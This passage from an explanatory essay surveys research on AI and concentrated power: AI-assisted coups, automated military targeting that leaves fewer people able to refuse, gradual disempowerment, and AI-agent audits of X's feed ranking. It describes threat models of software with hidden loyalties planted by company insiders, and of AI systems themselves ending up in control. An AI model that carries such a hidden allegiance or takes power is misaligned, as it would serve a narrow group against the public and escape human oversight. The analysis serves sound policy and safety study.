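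In 2025, Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought made a related argument about deliberate seizures of power. Coups have needed many supporters, they reason, but AI could do those supporters' work. A leader might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company might build a hidden loyalty into software that an army later installs. Or a small group might keep for itself a model far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

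AI is already reducing the number of analysts needed for targeting. In the US Army's Maven exercises, about 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000. With fewer people involved, it is less likely that someone will refuse to take part in an unlawful operation or expose it. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing or telling a journalist, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 86 per cent with 2,000 people (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰) and 2 per cent with 20. In practice, colleagues influence each other, and one refusal seldom stops an operation. But much of what the public knows about Lavender came from six officers who talked to reporters, and an army that automated their jobs would have fewer such witnesses.

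One objection is that people's refusal to take part was never a reliable check. Officials in Xinjiang detained thousands of people on a computer's recommendation. In 2014, 43 reservists and veterans of Unit 8200 publicly refused to take part in surveillance of Palestinians, but the unit later built its archive of calls. If people usually obey, automating their work removes less protection. States also still need people to make arrests, guard prisoners and maintain weapons, so a government with far fewer analysts would still depend on human support.

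AI models can refuse too, and Claude's restrictions have blocked requests from government users. But the developer decides what a model refuses, and the Pentagon responded by looking for suppliers with fewer restrictions. Someone planning a coup would also have to trust his AI systems, because few people would be willing to help him check them. That might deter him, but if he went ahead, the systems themselves might end up in control.

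Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory of gradual disempowerment describes a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that it includes only feedback loops that make matters worse, whereas real societies also organise, strike and pass laws against technologies they fear. He expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause conflict before the technology can do everything its critics predict. Kulveit and colleagues warned in 2025 that attempts to fix one system can shift the problem to another. For instance, if people ask the state to redistribute AI profits, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

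Jedlička's objection is a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but we can't tell from it which side would win the conflict. Better surveillance would help a government suppress that conflict. The most direct evidence for this route would be a fall in the number of people who must cooperate before a state can detain or kill someone. Inspectors could count these people for each type of operation and record how often any of them refused.

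### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but patients still have to wait for clinical trials. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers produced by leading AI agents.

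They still think AI can cause harm. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient to AI risks instead of relying mainly on safer models or slower progress. They consider resilience the most neglected defence.

The history of military AI partly supports the view that institutions determine how fast AI is adopted. Project Maven began in 2017 and had only about 50,000 users by January 2026. But that number then doubled in eight months, and in the war with Iran, commanders under pressure bypassed warnings about old intelligence to get targets faster. Clinical trials delay a drug because a regulator can keep it off the market. Few outsiders have that power over an army or an intelligence agency, and a government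 can weaken those that do. Institutions may therefore determine how fast AI spreads in surveillance and targeting, but still let it spread dangerously fast.

### Auditing feeds and correcting beliefs

Outsiders can use the same abilities to check the companies. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 AI-controlled accounts on X for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. Each account had one of 14 personas based on census data and surveys of political attitudes. A language model read each post and decided whether the account's persona would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

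The agents saw more than 200,000 posts in X's ranked and chronological feeds. The ranked feed contained more toxic and polarising content than the chronological one. It also showed more right-leaning posts to personas on both sides, and fewer left-leaning posts to right-leaning personas. This agrees with what Gauthier and colleagues found in real users' feeds a year earlier.

AI agents also allow a test that would be impossible with human volunteers. The researchers gave accounts with the same persona different ages, genders or locations, so any consistent difference in their feeds came from the platform's response to that detail. On average these details made little difference, but they changed some personas' feeds in opposite directions, which the average hides. The audit can't show how the posts would have affected real people, and X has since changed its ranking. A platform that gets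 better at removing fake accounts may also shut out auditors who use them.

Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, about 13 times the effect of their own stealth assistant. But participants in such trials have agreed to the conversation. Getting people's attention is as hard for a chatbot that corrects beliefs as for one that spreads propaganda, unless people choose to ask it whether something they have read is true.
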